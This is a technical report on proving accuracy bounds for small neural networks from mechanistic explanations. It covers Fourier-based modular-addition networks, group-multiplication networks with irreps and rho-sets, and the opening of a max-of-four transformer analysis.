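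Such averages suggest a tighter bound, which Yip and colleagues did not calculate. Substituting the Fourier series of |cos θ| cos(2θ − D) into the sum over neurons shows that the integration error depends only on the width-weighted averages of cos(2mφᵢ) and sin(2mφᵢ) for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their influence falls roughly as 1/m². A prover could compute the first 50 pairs of averages exactly, in 50 passes over the neurons, and assume the worst case for the rest, which can add at most about 0.04 on the scale where the signal peaks at 4/3. How much this would improve the published bounds depends on averages that the paper does not report, but the small true errors are encouraging.

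### A bound on a layer is not a bound on accuracy

Yip and colleagues call their error bounds non-vacuous because the bounds are smaller than the average signal. The integral therefore provably describes the neurons' combined output better than zero would. These bounds apply to an error inside the network, so they are one component of a compact proof and do not yet bound the network's accuracy.

The calculation also covers only part of the layer. It uses each neuron's main frequency and the absolute-value half of the ReLU. Yip and colleagues list what a complete bound would still have to include:

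- the linear half of the ReLU at the main frequency;
- the rest of the neurons' input, including their bias terms;
- the connections that reach the logits without passing through the neurons.

They also leave open the task of writing a simplified description of the whole network, which a complete proof needs and which a program must be able to check in time proportional to the number of weights. Their proposed description would list the key frequencies, the phases and widths of the neurons, and the planes in which the embedding and output layer place each frequency's circle.

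*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) later found a similar gap in a small language model that writes children's stories. It derives bounds using a crosscoder, which describes the activations of several layers as combinations of the same learned features. The bounds are non-vacuous for individual layers of neurons but vacuous for the full model. At each layer, the prover multiplies the error from the previous layer by the most that the new layer could stretch it, then adds a new error.

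The modular addition network has only one layer of neurons, which leaves little room for errors to compound in this way. The difficulty is that an error can be small compared with the signal but not compared with the margin between two answers.

### Testing whether the limits imply correct answers

The arithmetic below, again original to this report, compares the proved limits with the ideal margins from the calculated example. It gives the four frequencies equal strength and omits everything outside the absolute-value half of their main waves.

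The simplest method bounds each logit separately. Relative to a peak signal of 1, the four limits add up to just under 1.40, so the margin would have to exceed twice that, or 2.79. The method fails even for the pairs with the strongest signals, those with a = b, where the smallest margin is 2.11.

Bounding the difference between two logits works better, as it did in the calculated example. For answers that lie d apart, it multiplies both the slope bound and the mismatch term by 2sₖ, where sₖ = |sin(πkd/59)| as before. If εₖ is the limit relative to the peak signal, the correct answer is certain to win when

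Σₖ gₖ sₖ² > Σₖ εₖ gₖ sₖ for every d from 1 to 29.

For a = b, this holds for every wrong answer. For a − b = ±4, it fails at d = 20, where the left side is 0.171 and the right side is 0.190. The other 28 classes pass. The limits would therefore prove 3,363 of the 3,481 pairs correct, an accuracy of 96.6%.

These limits, though 30% to 44% of the peak, are far better than in the calculated example, where a stray weight could cause the same error however weak the signal was. Here, gₖ appears on both sides, so when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on a frequency's circle, that frequency's integration error shrinks along with its signal.

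However, the 96.6% no longer holds once the calculation includes the whole ReLU. Yip and colleagues also publish limits for that case, with lowest totals of 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34 for the four frequencies. The average signal is 0.42, so the limit at frequency 12 is larger than the signal. These totals use the half-turn refinement, although the whole ReLU curve, unlike the absolute-value curve, does not repeat every half-turn. Without the refinement, the totals are 0.68, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.42, and none is clearly below the average signal.

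Even with the lower set, the test fails for every input pair. In each of the 30 classes, the proof leaves open at least one of the wrong answers at d = 3 and d = 19. The proved accuracy falls from 96.6% to 0%, although the added half of the ReLU contributes nothing to the ideal signal.

A slope bound is needlessly loose for the linear half. For a pure wave, that half is a sum of products cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ) · cos(wc + ψᵢ), each multiplied by the neuron's width. Expanding the products leaves four width-weighted sums per frequency, over the cosines and sines of φᵢ − ψᵢ and φᵢ + ψᵢ. A prover can compute these sums exactly in one pass over the neurons and use them for every input. Yip and colleagues measured the linear half's errors by brute force and found them to be only 0.02 to 0.06, on the scale where the signal peaks at 4/3.

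This change would remove most of the looseness that the linear half adds. The proof would still have to allow for the weights outside each neuron's main frequency, and at a − b = ±4 the limits for the absolute-value half alone already exceed the margin.

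## When the leftover has a pattern: second frequencies and square waves

In the networks of Yip and colleagues, part of the weight outside each neuron's main frequency follows a rule. A prover who can state this rule can include that part in the explanation.

### A second wave at twice the main frequency

For nearly every neuron in the main network, the second-strongest frequency in the input weights is twice the strongest. Neurons of frequency 12 have a smaller wave at 24. Neurons of frequency 22 have one at 15, because frequencies 44 and 59 − 44 = 15 give the same cosine on 59 points. If the main wave has phase φ, the second has a phase of about 2φ + π. Across all 151 networks, about 84% of neurons follow this frequency pattern. Among those neurons, the phase rule holds with an R² above 0.9 for most combinations of network and key frequency.

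The second wave therefore adds only one new number per neuron, its amplitude β relative to the main wave. We can find its effect on the logits using the same change of variables as before, with w = 2πk/p, θ = φ + w(a + b)/2 and D = w(a + b − c). For now, we set β = 1 and assume the second wave is the neuron's only input.

1. The average of cos(2wa + 2φ + π) and cos(2wb + 2φ + π) is −cos(w(a − b)) · cos 2θ.
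2. The output weight is still cos(2θ − D), so the output wave now has the same frequency in θ as the input wave.
3. The absolute-value half of the ReLU contributes nothing, because |cos 2θ| contains no wave of that frequency.
4. The linear half contributes −½cos(w(a − b)) · ∫ cos 2θ cos(2θ − D) dθ over a full turn, and the integral equals π cos D.

The result is

−(π/2) cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

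The last factor is the clock signal. Since cos(w(a − b)) = 2gₖ² − 1, where gₖ is the pizza algorithm's shrinking factor, its strength is (π/2)(1 − 2gₖ²). It is largest when gₖ = 0, where the pizza signal vanishes. It falls to zero at gₖ ≈ 0.71 and is negative for pairs with a stronger pizza signal. The second wave therefore helps pairs with a weak pizza signal, such as those with a − b = ±4, and hurts pairs with a strong one. Without the extra π in the phase, it would do the opposite.

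### Two waves inside one ReLU

In the network, both waves enter the same ReLU, and the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. Yip and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by putting the main wave, the second wave and a constant into one integral. The logit for each key frequency is then cos(w(a + b − c)) multiplied by an integral that depends only on a − b. The argument works for any neuron response that is symmetric in a and b and does not change when the angles change sign, so the 30 classes of input pairs still apply.

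They don't evaluate that integral. They also write that the correct answer scores highest if the neuron's response is never negative. Every ReLU response meets that condition, but the correct answer scores highest only if the integral itself is positive.

Evaluating it numerically without the constant shows that, for weak pairs, the simple sum is furthest off when the two waves reach the ReLU with equal strength. The true signal is then about 24% below the sum of the separate signals. The sum is nearly exact when the main wave is much stronger, but when the main wave is much weaker, only the second wave's contribution remains. The signal stays positive in all these cases.

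### Clock logits from a pizza network

The second wave also explains why the clock formula fits the main network's complete logits better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the pizza formula fit better (0.99 against 0.85). This matches the derivation, in which a small second wave acts almost entirely through the linear half.

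They also fitted the logits with two terms per key frequency, Cₖgₖ + Dₖcos(w(a − b)), each multiplied by the clock signal. At one frequency C is 15.1 and D is −3.9, and at another they are 11.2 and −3.3. With the first pair of values, the signal's amplitude varies only between 26% and about 74% of C, whereas in a pure pizza it would vary between zero and 100%. The clock formula assumes a constant amplitude, so it fits better when the variation is smaller. If every frequency had that ratio of D to C, the R² would be about 0.96 for the clock and 0.93 for the pizza. The fitted terms therefore explain why the clock formula fits better, but they don't explain the whole gap between the two.

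Yip and colleagues overstate the benefit in one place. Rewriting the second term with gₖ gives 2Dₖgₖ² − Dₖ, but they print the first part as 2Dₖ²gₖ² and conclude that it also helps the network. Since Dₖ is negative, 2Dₖgₖ² lowers the signal, most of all for pairs with a = b. They note that the network would still work with the absolute-value half alone, so the second wave increases the margins of weak pairs but isn't needed for correct answers.

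### What a proof could gain

No published accuracy bound for modular addition seems to use the second frequency. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites a related result for networks that learn group operations, where a more detailed explanation tightened a bound without lengthening the proof. We can estimate the possible gain for modular addition by adding the second wave to the calculated example, with D = −0.26C at all four key frequencies. This calculation is our own.

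| | Main wave only | With the second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Thinnest margin in any class | 0.34 | about 0.80 |
| Thinnest margin for a = b | 2.11 | about 1.5 |
| Unexplained variance at which the proof stops covering every pair | 0.05% | about 0.27% |
| Unexplained variance at which it covers no pair | 1.6% | about 0.8% |

The second wave makes the classes more alike. With it, the unexplained variance can be about five times as large before the proof fails to cover a first pair, but the bound becomes vacuous at a lower level of unexplained variance.

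Whether this would make the proof work for a real network depends on how much variance remains after the second wave is accounted for. The fitted values of C and D imply that β is about 0.11 to 0.13, so the second wave holds roughly 1.2% to 1.5% of a neuron's input variance. If the whole leftover is 4% of the variance, at least 2.5% is still unexplained and the bound remains 0%, but if the leftover is 1.5%, the second wave explains nearly all of it. Yip and colleagues report that the wave at twice the main frequency ranks second, but not what share of the leftover it makes up.

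A prover can also tighten the bound without finding a pattern in the leftover, by computing the linear half of the ReLU directly. Yip and colleagues point out that a 59 × 59 table, with one column for each input, can store this half's entire effect, and the prover then adds the columns for a and b. Filling the table takes 512 × 59² ≈ 1.8 million multiplications, which is more than their target of one step per weight but only 1/59 of brute force. Because the table includes the leftover's actual effect on this half, after any cancellation between neurons, the proof needs a worst-case allowance only for the absolute-value half. This cuts the allowance from 4r to 2r per frequency. If the deviations in the table turn out to be negligible, the proof can tolerate about four times as much unexplained variance.

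### Where the pattern stops

Yip and colleagues looked for similar rules in the third- and fourth-largest frequencies and found one case, among the third-largest. Neurons whose main frequency is 12 have a component at 36 = 3 × 12 with a phase of about 3φ + π. But 36 is also 2 × 18, the second frequency of the neurons whose main frequency is 18. All neurons take the same embedding as input, and it must already contain a wave at 36 for the frequency-18 neurons, which probably explains why the frequency-12 neurons have that component too. The phases of the fourth-largest frequencies showed no pattern.

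In this network, a short description covers the second frequency and a small part of the third. The rest may still have some order, since the test looked only for a straight-line relation between phases. A flat spectrum, like that of Memana's frozen neuron, doesn't imply disorder either. For example, a list with a single nonzero entry has a flat spectrum, yet the entry's position and value describe the list completely. A leftover's pattern is useful for a proof if its description is short and the prover can work out how the leftover affects the logits.

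Patterns also differ between networks. He et al. initialized the neurons of a p = 23 network as pure waves, and other frequencies appeared during training. After 30,000 steps, a neuron of frequency k had small input components at 3k and 5k, and small output components at 2k and 3k. In their theory for large p, the push from training towards r times the main frequency shrinks as 1/r², and one layer is pushed only towards odd multiples. This is the output layer in the proposition as printed, but the experiment suggests it is the input layer, and the proof's formula for the output layer is nonzero at every multiple.

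Odd multiples at the input are a different pattern from the doubled frequency in the networks Yip and colleagues studied. Width also matters, since McCracken and colleagues found that allowing a second sine improved the fit mainly in narrow networks. A prover therefore can't apply a rule from one network to another without checking that it holds there.

### Square waves in trained weights

Odd multiples are also the signature of a square wave, which stays at a height A for half of each cycle and at −A for the other half. With A = 1, its Fourier series is

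(4/π) [cos x − (1/3) cos 3x + (1/5) cos 5x − …].

The main wave has amplitude 4/π and explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance. The wave at three times its frequency explains another 9%, and the wave at five times its frequency about 3%. A prover who models the weights as one cosine leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, far more than any version of the calculated example allows. But this leftover contains no new information, because the square wave's frequency, phase and height determine all of it.

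Swaroop found weights of roughly this shape in ReLU networks for p = 97. Each network had 256 neurons and separate input weights for a and b, and was trained on 30% of the pairs. About 233 of the 256 neurons had one clearly dominant frequency. In all of these neurons, the two lists of input weights and the output weights shared that frequency, and the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases.

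The input weights only partly match a square wave. One of Swaroop's measures is the share of input weights within 10% of the wave's upper or lower level. By a simple calculation, a perfect square wave would score 1 and a pure cosine about 0.30. The ReLU networks scored 0.68. Networks with a squaring activation scored 0.27 once Swaroop removed their dead neurons, so their weights look like cosines. In the widest ReLU networks, the components at 3k and 5k reached 0.22 and 0.07 of the main amplitude, compared with 1/3 and 1/5 for a perfect square wave. The components at other multiples of k were at 0.04 to 0.06, so the one at 5k is barely larger. Swaroop attributes the shortfall to noise and to intermediate values where the wave changes sign.

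Swaroop also reports a statistical test in favour of square waves, with p-values below 10⁻⁵ for every seed. The test compares neurons that have a dominant frequency with neurons that don't, to determine which group is relatively closer to a square wave than to a cosine. A positive result doesn't establish that the first group is closer to a square wave in absolute terms, so the measured levels and multiples are better evidence.

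### Networks built from ideal waves

To see whether the shape matters, Swaroop compared the exact-cosine networks described earlier with versions that use square waves. With square input weights of height 1, the sum of a neuron's two inputs is 2, 0 or −2. The neuron therefore responds only if a and b both fall in the positive half of its cycle, which happens for about a quarter of the pairs. Averaged over the phases, its contribution to an answer c is (2/π²) cos(2πk(c − a − b)/p). For cosine inputs the factor is 4/(3π²), as in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*.

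The table gives the mean and variance of one neuron's contribution to the correct answer, followed by the average accuracy over 40 random seeds.

| Input and output weights | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ standard deviation | Accuracy, 128 neurons | Accuracy, 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, cosine | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.281 | 74.8% | 97.9% |
| Square, cosine | 0.203 | 0.459 | 0.299 | 79.7% | 98.5% |
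| Square, square | 0.250 | 0.938 | 0.258 | 65.1% | 93.8% |

The ratio of mean to standard deviation predicts the order of the accuracies. For cosine outputs, the correct answer's expected lead over any wrong answer is at least the mean times (N − 96), where N is the number of neurons. With 256 neurons, this lower bound is about 32 for square inputs and 22 for cosine inputs. Swaroop proves that all three designs reach perfect accuracy with probability 1 as N grows. With a squaring activation, cosine inputs do best, which may be why square waves appeared only in the ReLU networks.

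These results don't yet provide a proof about a trained network. With square waves, about half of the pairs have one positive and one negative input, and their ideal sum is exactly zero. The ReLU is then at its threshold, so any positive error in the weights passes through. In the calculated example, a prover could tighten the bound by ignoring neurons that were safely switched off, but here a neuron is in that state for only about a quarter of the pairs. The networks also have only about five neurons for each of the 48 frequencies, which is too few for the integral over phases to be accurate one frequency at a time.

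Swaroop's other experiment replaced the weights of trained networks with ideal waves, keeping only each neuron's frequency and phases. For networks trained on clean data, the shape of the wave hardly affected accuracy. On held-out pairs, the trained networks scored 99.98%, the cosine version 99.96% and the version with square inputs 99.92%. An idealised network built from cosines may therefore answer almost every pair correctly even when cosines describe the trained weights poorly.

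When 30% of the training labels were wrong, however, the trained networks reached only 0.40% on held-out pairs, while the version with square inputs reached 95.8% and the cosine version 94.3%. The frequencies and phases were nearly good enough to solve the task, but the parts of the weights that Swaroop discarded made the answers wrong. An idealised network's accuracy can be almost unrelated to that of the network it came from, so a proof has to bound the distance between the two, even if the idealised network looks like a convincing explanation.

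A leftover can also have a pattern in the answers themselves. Jha's 2026 workshop paper, *Noise-Tolerant Verification of Compositional Boolean Recovery*, treats each output bit of a network as a Boolean function and measures how far the network is from each candidate rule. This ranked the correct rule first in 23 of 25 cases across parity, modular addition and modular multiplication. An exact algebraic comparison is too brittle, because a network only a few hundred bit flips from the parity rule can require a formula with 24,998 terms.

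The leftover is the set of inputs on which the network and the rule disagree. For modular multiplication, a simple risk score separated inputs whose failure rates differed by a factor of 3 to 10. A prover can use such a score to choose the inputs most worth checking one by one, but a lower bound on accuracy still needs a guarantee for the inputs that the prover skips.

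## Group-multiplication networks: measuring the distance to an idealised network

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group, and bounded the distance between the trained networks and their idealised versions. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of their 100 main networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. Unlike the error limits for p = 59, these bounds apply to the accuracy of whole networks.

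### From frequencies to representations

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third. One element (the identity, e) leaves every other element unchanged, and each element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to p − 1 with addition modulo p form a cyclic group, the simplest kind of group. Wu and colleagues mainly studied S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The product xy means rearranging by y and then by x, and the order usually matters. There are 120² = 14,400 input pairs.

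A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In modular addition, each frequency k gives a representation in which ρ(a) rotates the plane by the angle 2πka/p. Rotating by the angle for b and then by the angle for a is the same as rotating once by the angle for a + b. The waves cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) are the entries of the rotation matrix.

An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. S5 has seven, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. These matrices have 120 entries in total, and every list of 120 numbers can be written as a combination of them in exactly one way, just as every list of p numbers can be written as a combination of the p waves. Irreps therefore take the place of frequencies, and a neuron's leftover is the part of its weights that its main irrep does not reproduce. *Math for AI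 safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that the choice of irreps varies from one random seed to the next. A prover therefore has to read the irreps off the trained weights, as with key frequencies.

### A sum that the inputs only rearrange

The networks have one layer of m = 128 neurons. Because xy and yx can differ, each neuron has separate weights for the left input, lᵢ(x), and the right input, rᵢ(y). With output weights vᵢ(z), the logit of answer z is

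logit(x, y, z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ vᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of one irrep are organised around what they call a ρ-set. This is a finite set of vectors that the matrices ρ(g) only permute, so that applying ρ(g) to any vector in the set gives another vector in the set. For one of the four-dimensional irreps of S5, known as the standard irrep, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. The idealised network has a neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors from the set, with weights

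l(x) = b · ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′, v(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′,

where the vector a is the same for all pairs. The sum over these neurons has a symmetry that takes three steps to derive.

1. Replace b by ρ(x)b and b′ by ρ(y⁻¹)b′ throughout the sum. Both matrices only permute the set, so the sum still runs over the same pairs in a different order, and its total doesn't change.
2. The input to the ReLU becomes a · (b − b′), which contains neither x nor y.
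3. The output weight becomes −b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′.

The logit therefore depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Every input pair produces the same 120 logits, assigned to different answers, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs.

For the standard irrep, one can also see why the correct answer wins. Write a₁ to a₅ for the products of a with the five vectors, and σ for the rearrangement x⁻¹zy⁻¹. By a lemma of Wu and colleagues, the logit simplifies to

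constant − Σⱼ ReLU(a_σ(j) − aⱼ).

The sum is the total of the increases when σ rearranges the five numbers. It is zero for the identity. If the five numbers are all different, every other rearrangement increases at least one of them and so has a lower logit. The wrong answer with the highest logit swaps the two objects whose numbers are closest, and the margin is the difference between those two numbers. A network that uses several irreps adds their logits, which can widen the margin.

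The sign irrep, which assigns +1 or −1 to each rearrangement, needs only two neurons and a bias term. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derived nearly the same structure for the larger irreps theoretically, in networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLU. The weight matrices in its construction have rank one, and the paper describes this as essentially equivalent to the claim about ρ-sets.

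### Testing the margin against the distance

The verifier is a program that takes the trained weights and a label for each neuron, which gives the neuron's irrep and its place in a ρ-set. It must return a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the labels are wrong, so it checks them.

1. It checks that each labelled set really is a ρ-set, that a is constant within each circuit and that every pair (b, b′) has the same total strength.
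2. It builds the idealised network from the labels.
3. It runs the idealised network on a single input pair and computes the margin M, which by symmetry holds for every pair.
4. For each pair (x, y), it computes an upper bound L(x, y) on the harm that the difference between the real and idealised logits can do.
5. It returns the share of pairs for which M is greater than L(x, y).

To define L, take one input pair and let f(z) be the real logit of answer z and f̃(z) the idealised one. Then

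L = [f̃(xy) − f(xy)] + max |f(z) − f̃(z)|, with the maximum over the wrong answers z.

The first term is how far the real network's correct logit falls below the idealised one. The second is the most any wrong logit can have gained. The real margin is therefore at least M − L, so the network is certain to be right if M > L.

This is sharper than requiring the margin to exceed 2ε, where ε bounds the error in any logit. The verifier can compute the correct answer's error exactly, because that takes only one logit per input pair. If the leftover raises the correct logit, the first term is negative, which makes the proof easier. Only the wrong answers need a worst-case bound, because there are 119 of them per pair and computing all their logits would amount to brute force.

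### Bounding the distance with norms

To bound the errors of the wrong answers, Wu and colleagues separate the error in the output weights from the error in the input weights. Let hᵢ be the real activation of neuron i for the pair (x, y), and let a tilde mark idealised values. Adding and subtracting ṽᵢ(z)hᵢ gives

f(z) − f̃(z) = Σᵢ (vᵢ(z) − ṽᵢ(z)) hᵢ + Σᵢ ṽᵢ(z) (hᵢ − h̃ᵢ) + (difference in bias).

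The first sum contains the output-weight error multiplied by the real activations. The second contains the idealised output weights multiplied by the activation error, which comes entirely from the input weights.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each sum to the product of two lengths, where the length (or norm) of a list is the square root of its sum of squares. For every answer z,

|f(z) − f̃(z)| ≤ ΔV · ‖h‖ + V · ‖h − h̃‖ + Δbias.

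Here ΔV is the length of the longest output-weight error vector for any answer, V is the length of the longest idealised output-weight vector, and Δbias is the largest difference in bias. The verifier computes these three numbers once. For each input pair, it then needs only the lengths of h and h − h̃, so it no longer has to go through the answers one by one.

A version that needs less computation also avoids going through every input pair. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so ‖h − h̃‖ is at most the norm of the error in the left weights for x plus the norm of the error in the right weights for y. Similarly, ‖h‖ is at most the norm of the left weights for x plus the norm of the right weights for y. Taking the largest value of each norm, over all x for the left weights and all y for the right weights, gives a single bound for the whole network.

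The table compares the costs for a group with n elements, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | What it goes through | Cost | Cost for S5 with 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | every pair and every answer | m·n³ | 221 million |
| Activation norms | every pair | m·n² | 1.8 million |
| Weight norms | every weight | m·n | 15,360 |

Wu and colleagues used activation norms for their published bounds. With weight norms, the distance is the same for every pair, and so is the margin, so the proved accuracy can only be 100% or 0%. Activation norms allow values in between, because a pair with small activation errors can pass even if others fail.

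Neither version accounts for cancellation between neurons, because Cauchy–Schwarz allows for the case in which the activation errors line up exactly with the output weights of some wrong answer. But the version with activation norms uses the measured size of the errors for each pair, and it leaves out neurons that are switched off in both networks.

The lemma that turns these norms into an accuracy bound contains a mistake as printed. It only requires the margin to exceed the norm bound, which allows for an error in the correct logit or in the wrong one, but not in both. With weight norms alone, the margin has to exceed twice the bound. The description of the verifier includes the missing term for the correct answer, so the published results are sound if the code follows that description.

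### Results for S5

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same random sample of pairs, equal in size to 40% of all pairs. They then compared the verifier with brute force.

| | Brute force | Verifier, all 100 networks | Verifier, the 55 networks that fit the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proved accuracy | 100% | 50.4% | 91.7% |
| Mean time | 2.20 s | 0.75 s | – |

Few networks have a bound near the mean of 50.4%, because most of the bounds are close to either 100% or 0%. The 55 networks that fit the explanation have a mean bound of 91.7%, which contributes 0.55 × 91.7% = 50.4% to the overall mean, so the bounds for the other 45 must be almost exactly zero. All but ten of the 55 have a bound of at least 95%, so those ten must average between 54% and 77%.

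The verifier is only about three times as fast as brute force, although the formulas differ by a factor of 120. The formulas omit constant factors and the work of checking the labels, which matter a lot for such a small group. The 0.75 seconds also exclude the time needed to find the labels, which Wu and colleagues did automatically by fitting irreps to the weights and clustering the resulting vectors. The clustering was unreliable, so they repeated it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Choosing labels this way is legitimate because the verifier's bound is valid for any labels, but someone who wants to know the accuracy of one network would have to count the time spent finding them.

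Replacing all the weights with their idealised versions lowered the loss in all 55 networks. The difference between the original and idealised weights had therefore been raising the loss slightly, as in the network Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113.

The same method gave no useful bound on the loss, which also depends on how confidently the network answers. If the proof guarantees a real margin of at least t on a pair, the loss on that pair is at most log(1 + 119e⁻ᵗ). When t is barely above zero, the pair counts fully towards the proved accuracy, but the bound on its loss is still about log 120 ≈ 4.79, the loss of a network that gives every answer the same logit. The actual losses were about 0.03. Proving a loss that low would take a guaranteed margin of about 8.3 on a typical pair, so the allowance for the leftover weakens the loss bound much more than the accuracy bound.

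### Two ways in which the explanation fails

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found two departures from the idealised design.

In some networks, the vector a differs between neurons of the same circuit. Rearranging the sum then no longer removes x and y from the ReLU, so the margin can vary from pair to pair and a single run can't establish it. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training found a worse solution. The different versions of a still all lie in one plane, but no proof has yet used this pattern.

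In other networks, some pairs (b, b′) have no neuron. The sum is then incomplete, so changing x or y no longer just reorders its terms. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms, much as a modular addition network approximates an integral.

A shortage of neurons may contribute to this, because a complete circuit needs n² neurons for a ρ-set of size n. The standard irrep needs 5² = 25 neurons, one of the five-dimensional irreps needs 36, and the other four-dimensional irrep needs 100. The six-dimensional irrep needs 400, which is more than the whole network has. How often networks learn each irrep follows the size of its smallest ρ-set, not its dimension. This explains why networks learn the standard irrep much more often than the other four-dimensional irrep, which had puzzled earlier researchers.

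The results for two other groups fit this account only in part. For S4, the group of all 24 rearrangements of four objects, 48 of 100 networks with 64 neurons each did not fit the explanation. For A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, 78 of 100 networks did not fit. One ρ-set in an A5 network forms the 12 corners of an icosahedron, so its complete circuit has 144 pairs. Wu and colleagues observed that networks miss more pairs when the ρ-sets are large relative to the group. But doubling the width to 256 neurons for A5 and weakening the weight decay made no significant difference, so limited network capacity can't be the only reason. The verifier still gave non-vacuous bounds for some networks on each group.

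### Why the method does not carry over directly to modular addition

The norm bound uses no property of groups, so it would work unchanged for a modular addition network. Applying it to the calculated example, with measured activation errors, would cut the allowance for each frequency from 4r to about 2.2r if a neuron's leftovers at a and b are unrelated. With a 4% leftover, the smaller allowance is still almost half of the ideal amplitude.

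The difficulty is the margin. For p = 59, the rotations of a single frequency carry any vector through 59 different positions, so the smallest ρ-set has 59 vectors. A complete circuit would need 59² = 3,481 neurons per frequency, but the trained network has only 512 neurons in total. It instead uses a single sum over phases, which approximates an integral. Incomplete circuits, which are a defect in some S5 networks, are therefore normal in modular addition networks.

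A single sum would also be exactly symmetric if each frequency had 59 equally strong neurons with evenly spaced phases, because adding the same number to a and b would only rearrange the neurons. Trained phases are irregular, so a prover who uses the integral as the idealised network has to add the integration error to the distance. The prover could instead use an idealised network that keeps the trained phases and replaces only the shape of the weights. This makes the distance smaller, but the margin then varies with a and b, so a single run no longer covers every pair.

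Even perfect phases would leave the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which Wu and colleagues call the "Achilles' heel" of the single-sum strategy. The circuit for the sign irrep also saves neurons by using a single sum, but its bias term removes the unwanted part exactly. Modular addition networks have no such correction, so a single run would still not cover all 30 classes of input pairs.

### What a vacuous bound says about an explanation

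Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for a rival explanation, which Stander and colleagues had proposed in 2024. According to this explanation, each neuron's input weights are nearly constant on the cosets (shifted copies) of some subgroup (a subset of the group that is itself a group). In S5, a typical neuron is associated with a set X of rearrangements, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. If xy belongs to X, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it outputs zero. Otherwise, the neuron can activate, which lowers the logits of the answers in X. Together, many neurons rule out every answer but the correct one.

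This account doesn't specify how strongly a neuron fires when xy lies outside X, so the verifier has to assume the weakest total response that the neurons associated with X give to any such pair. The resulting margins were positive, but in every experiment the distance bound was much larger than the margins, and the proved accuracy was 0%. The explanation also leaves out the bias, whose whole range would have counted towards the distance, so Wu and colleagues trained separate networks without a bias term. The accuracy bounds for those networks were still 0%.

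The size of the leftover in the input weights does not explain this failure. Wu and colleagues chose the subgroups so that variation within cosets made up less than 1% of the variance of each neuron's input weights. A description can therefore account for more than 99% of that variance, and the proof can still fail because the description omits what is needed to establish a large margin.

From these results, Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against one. The coset case supports the second point. All the networks they examined have the coset pattern. The pattern also follows from their own explanation, because the group elements that leave a vector b fixed form a subgroup, and the neuron's weights are constant on that subgroup's cosets. The bound of 0% therefore came from a description that was true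 but incomplete. The 2024 preprint, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, presented the ρ-sets as unifying the coset account with an earlier one based on irreps, and the published version calls them a step towards that.

The two older accounts together are equivalent to the new one for the input weights of a single neuron. The new account also describes how the neurons fit together, with one neuron for every pair (b, b′) and the same a in all of them. This arrangement makes the margin identical for all inputs. The coset verifier lacked this information, so its bound had to cover the worst case.

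A vacuous bound can also result from a wrong or incomplete explanation, as it did in the 45 networks that departed from the ρ-set design. Wu and colleagues discovered this because the proofs failed. They also concede that some worst-case assumptions in the coset verifier may have been harsher than necessary, in which case a better proof from the same explanation might succeed. The bound is 0% in all these cases, so it does not identify the cause. A vacuous bound for a modular addition network would likewise be little evidence that its weights are not waves.

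The other half of the claim holds, provided the verifier needs less computation than brute force, which gives a perfectly tight bound without any explanation. When the verifier proves a high accuracy, it shows that on nearly every input pair the real logits stay close enough to the idealised ones to preserve the correct answer. A badly wrong description could hardly achieve that. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging accounts of neural networks, likewise measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the shortness of the proof.

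Experiments that alter a network and observe the effect have the opposite weakness. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with such tests on S5. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53 and got similar results, even though the coset account can't hold there, because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are the trivial one and itself. Reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to 0% in both cases, and reversing both signs left it at 99.7% for addition and 100% for S5. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss in both. Failing such a test would have counted strongly against the coset account, but passing it was weak support, since networks that work differently pass it too.

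## A maximum-of-four network: errors that multiply across matrices

Worst-case errors can also weaken proofs about networks that don't use Fourier frequencies. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, then wrote accuracy proofs for them. The main pattern in these networks is a single direction in a matrix, and it is much cleaner than the Fourier pattern in a modular addition network. The remainder is tiny, but it comes from multiplying four matrices, and bounding each multiplication separately overstates its effect about fiftyfold.

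### A table of scores with one dominant direction

Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network has one attention head and no neurons. Training used less than 2.5% of the sequences, and the networks reached an average accuracy of 99.92%.

The network gives its answer at the last position. There, the attention head assigns a score to each of the four numbers, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Larger numbers get higher scores, so most of the weight usually goes to the largest one, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

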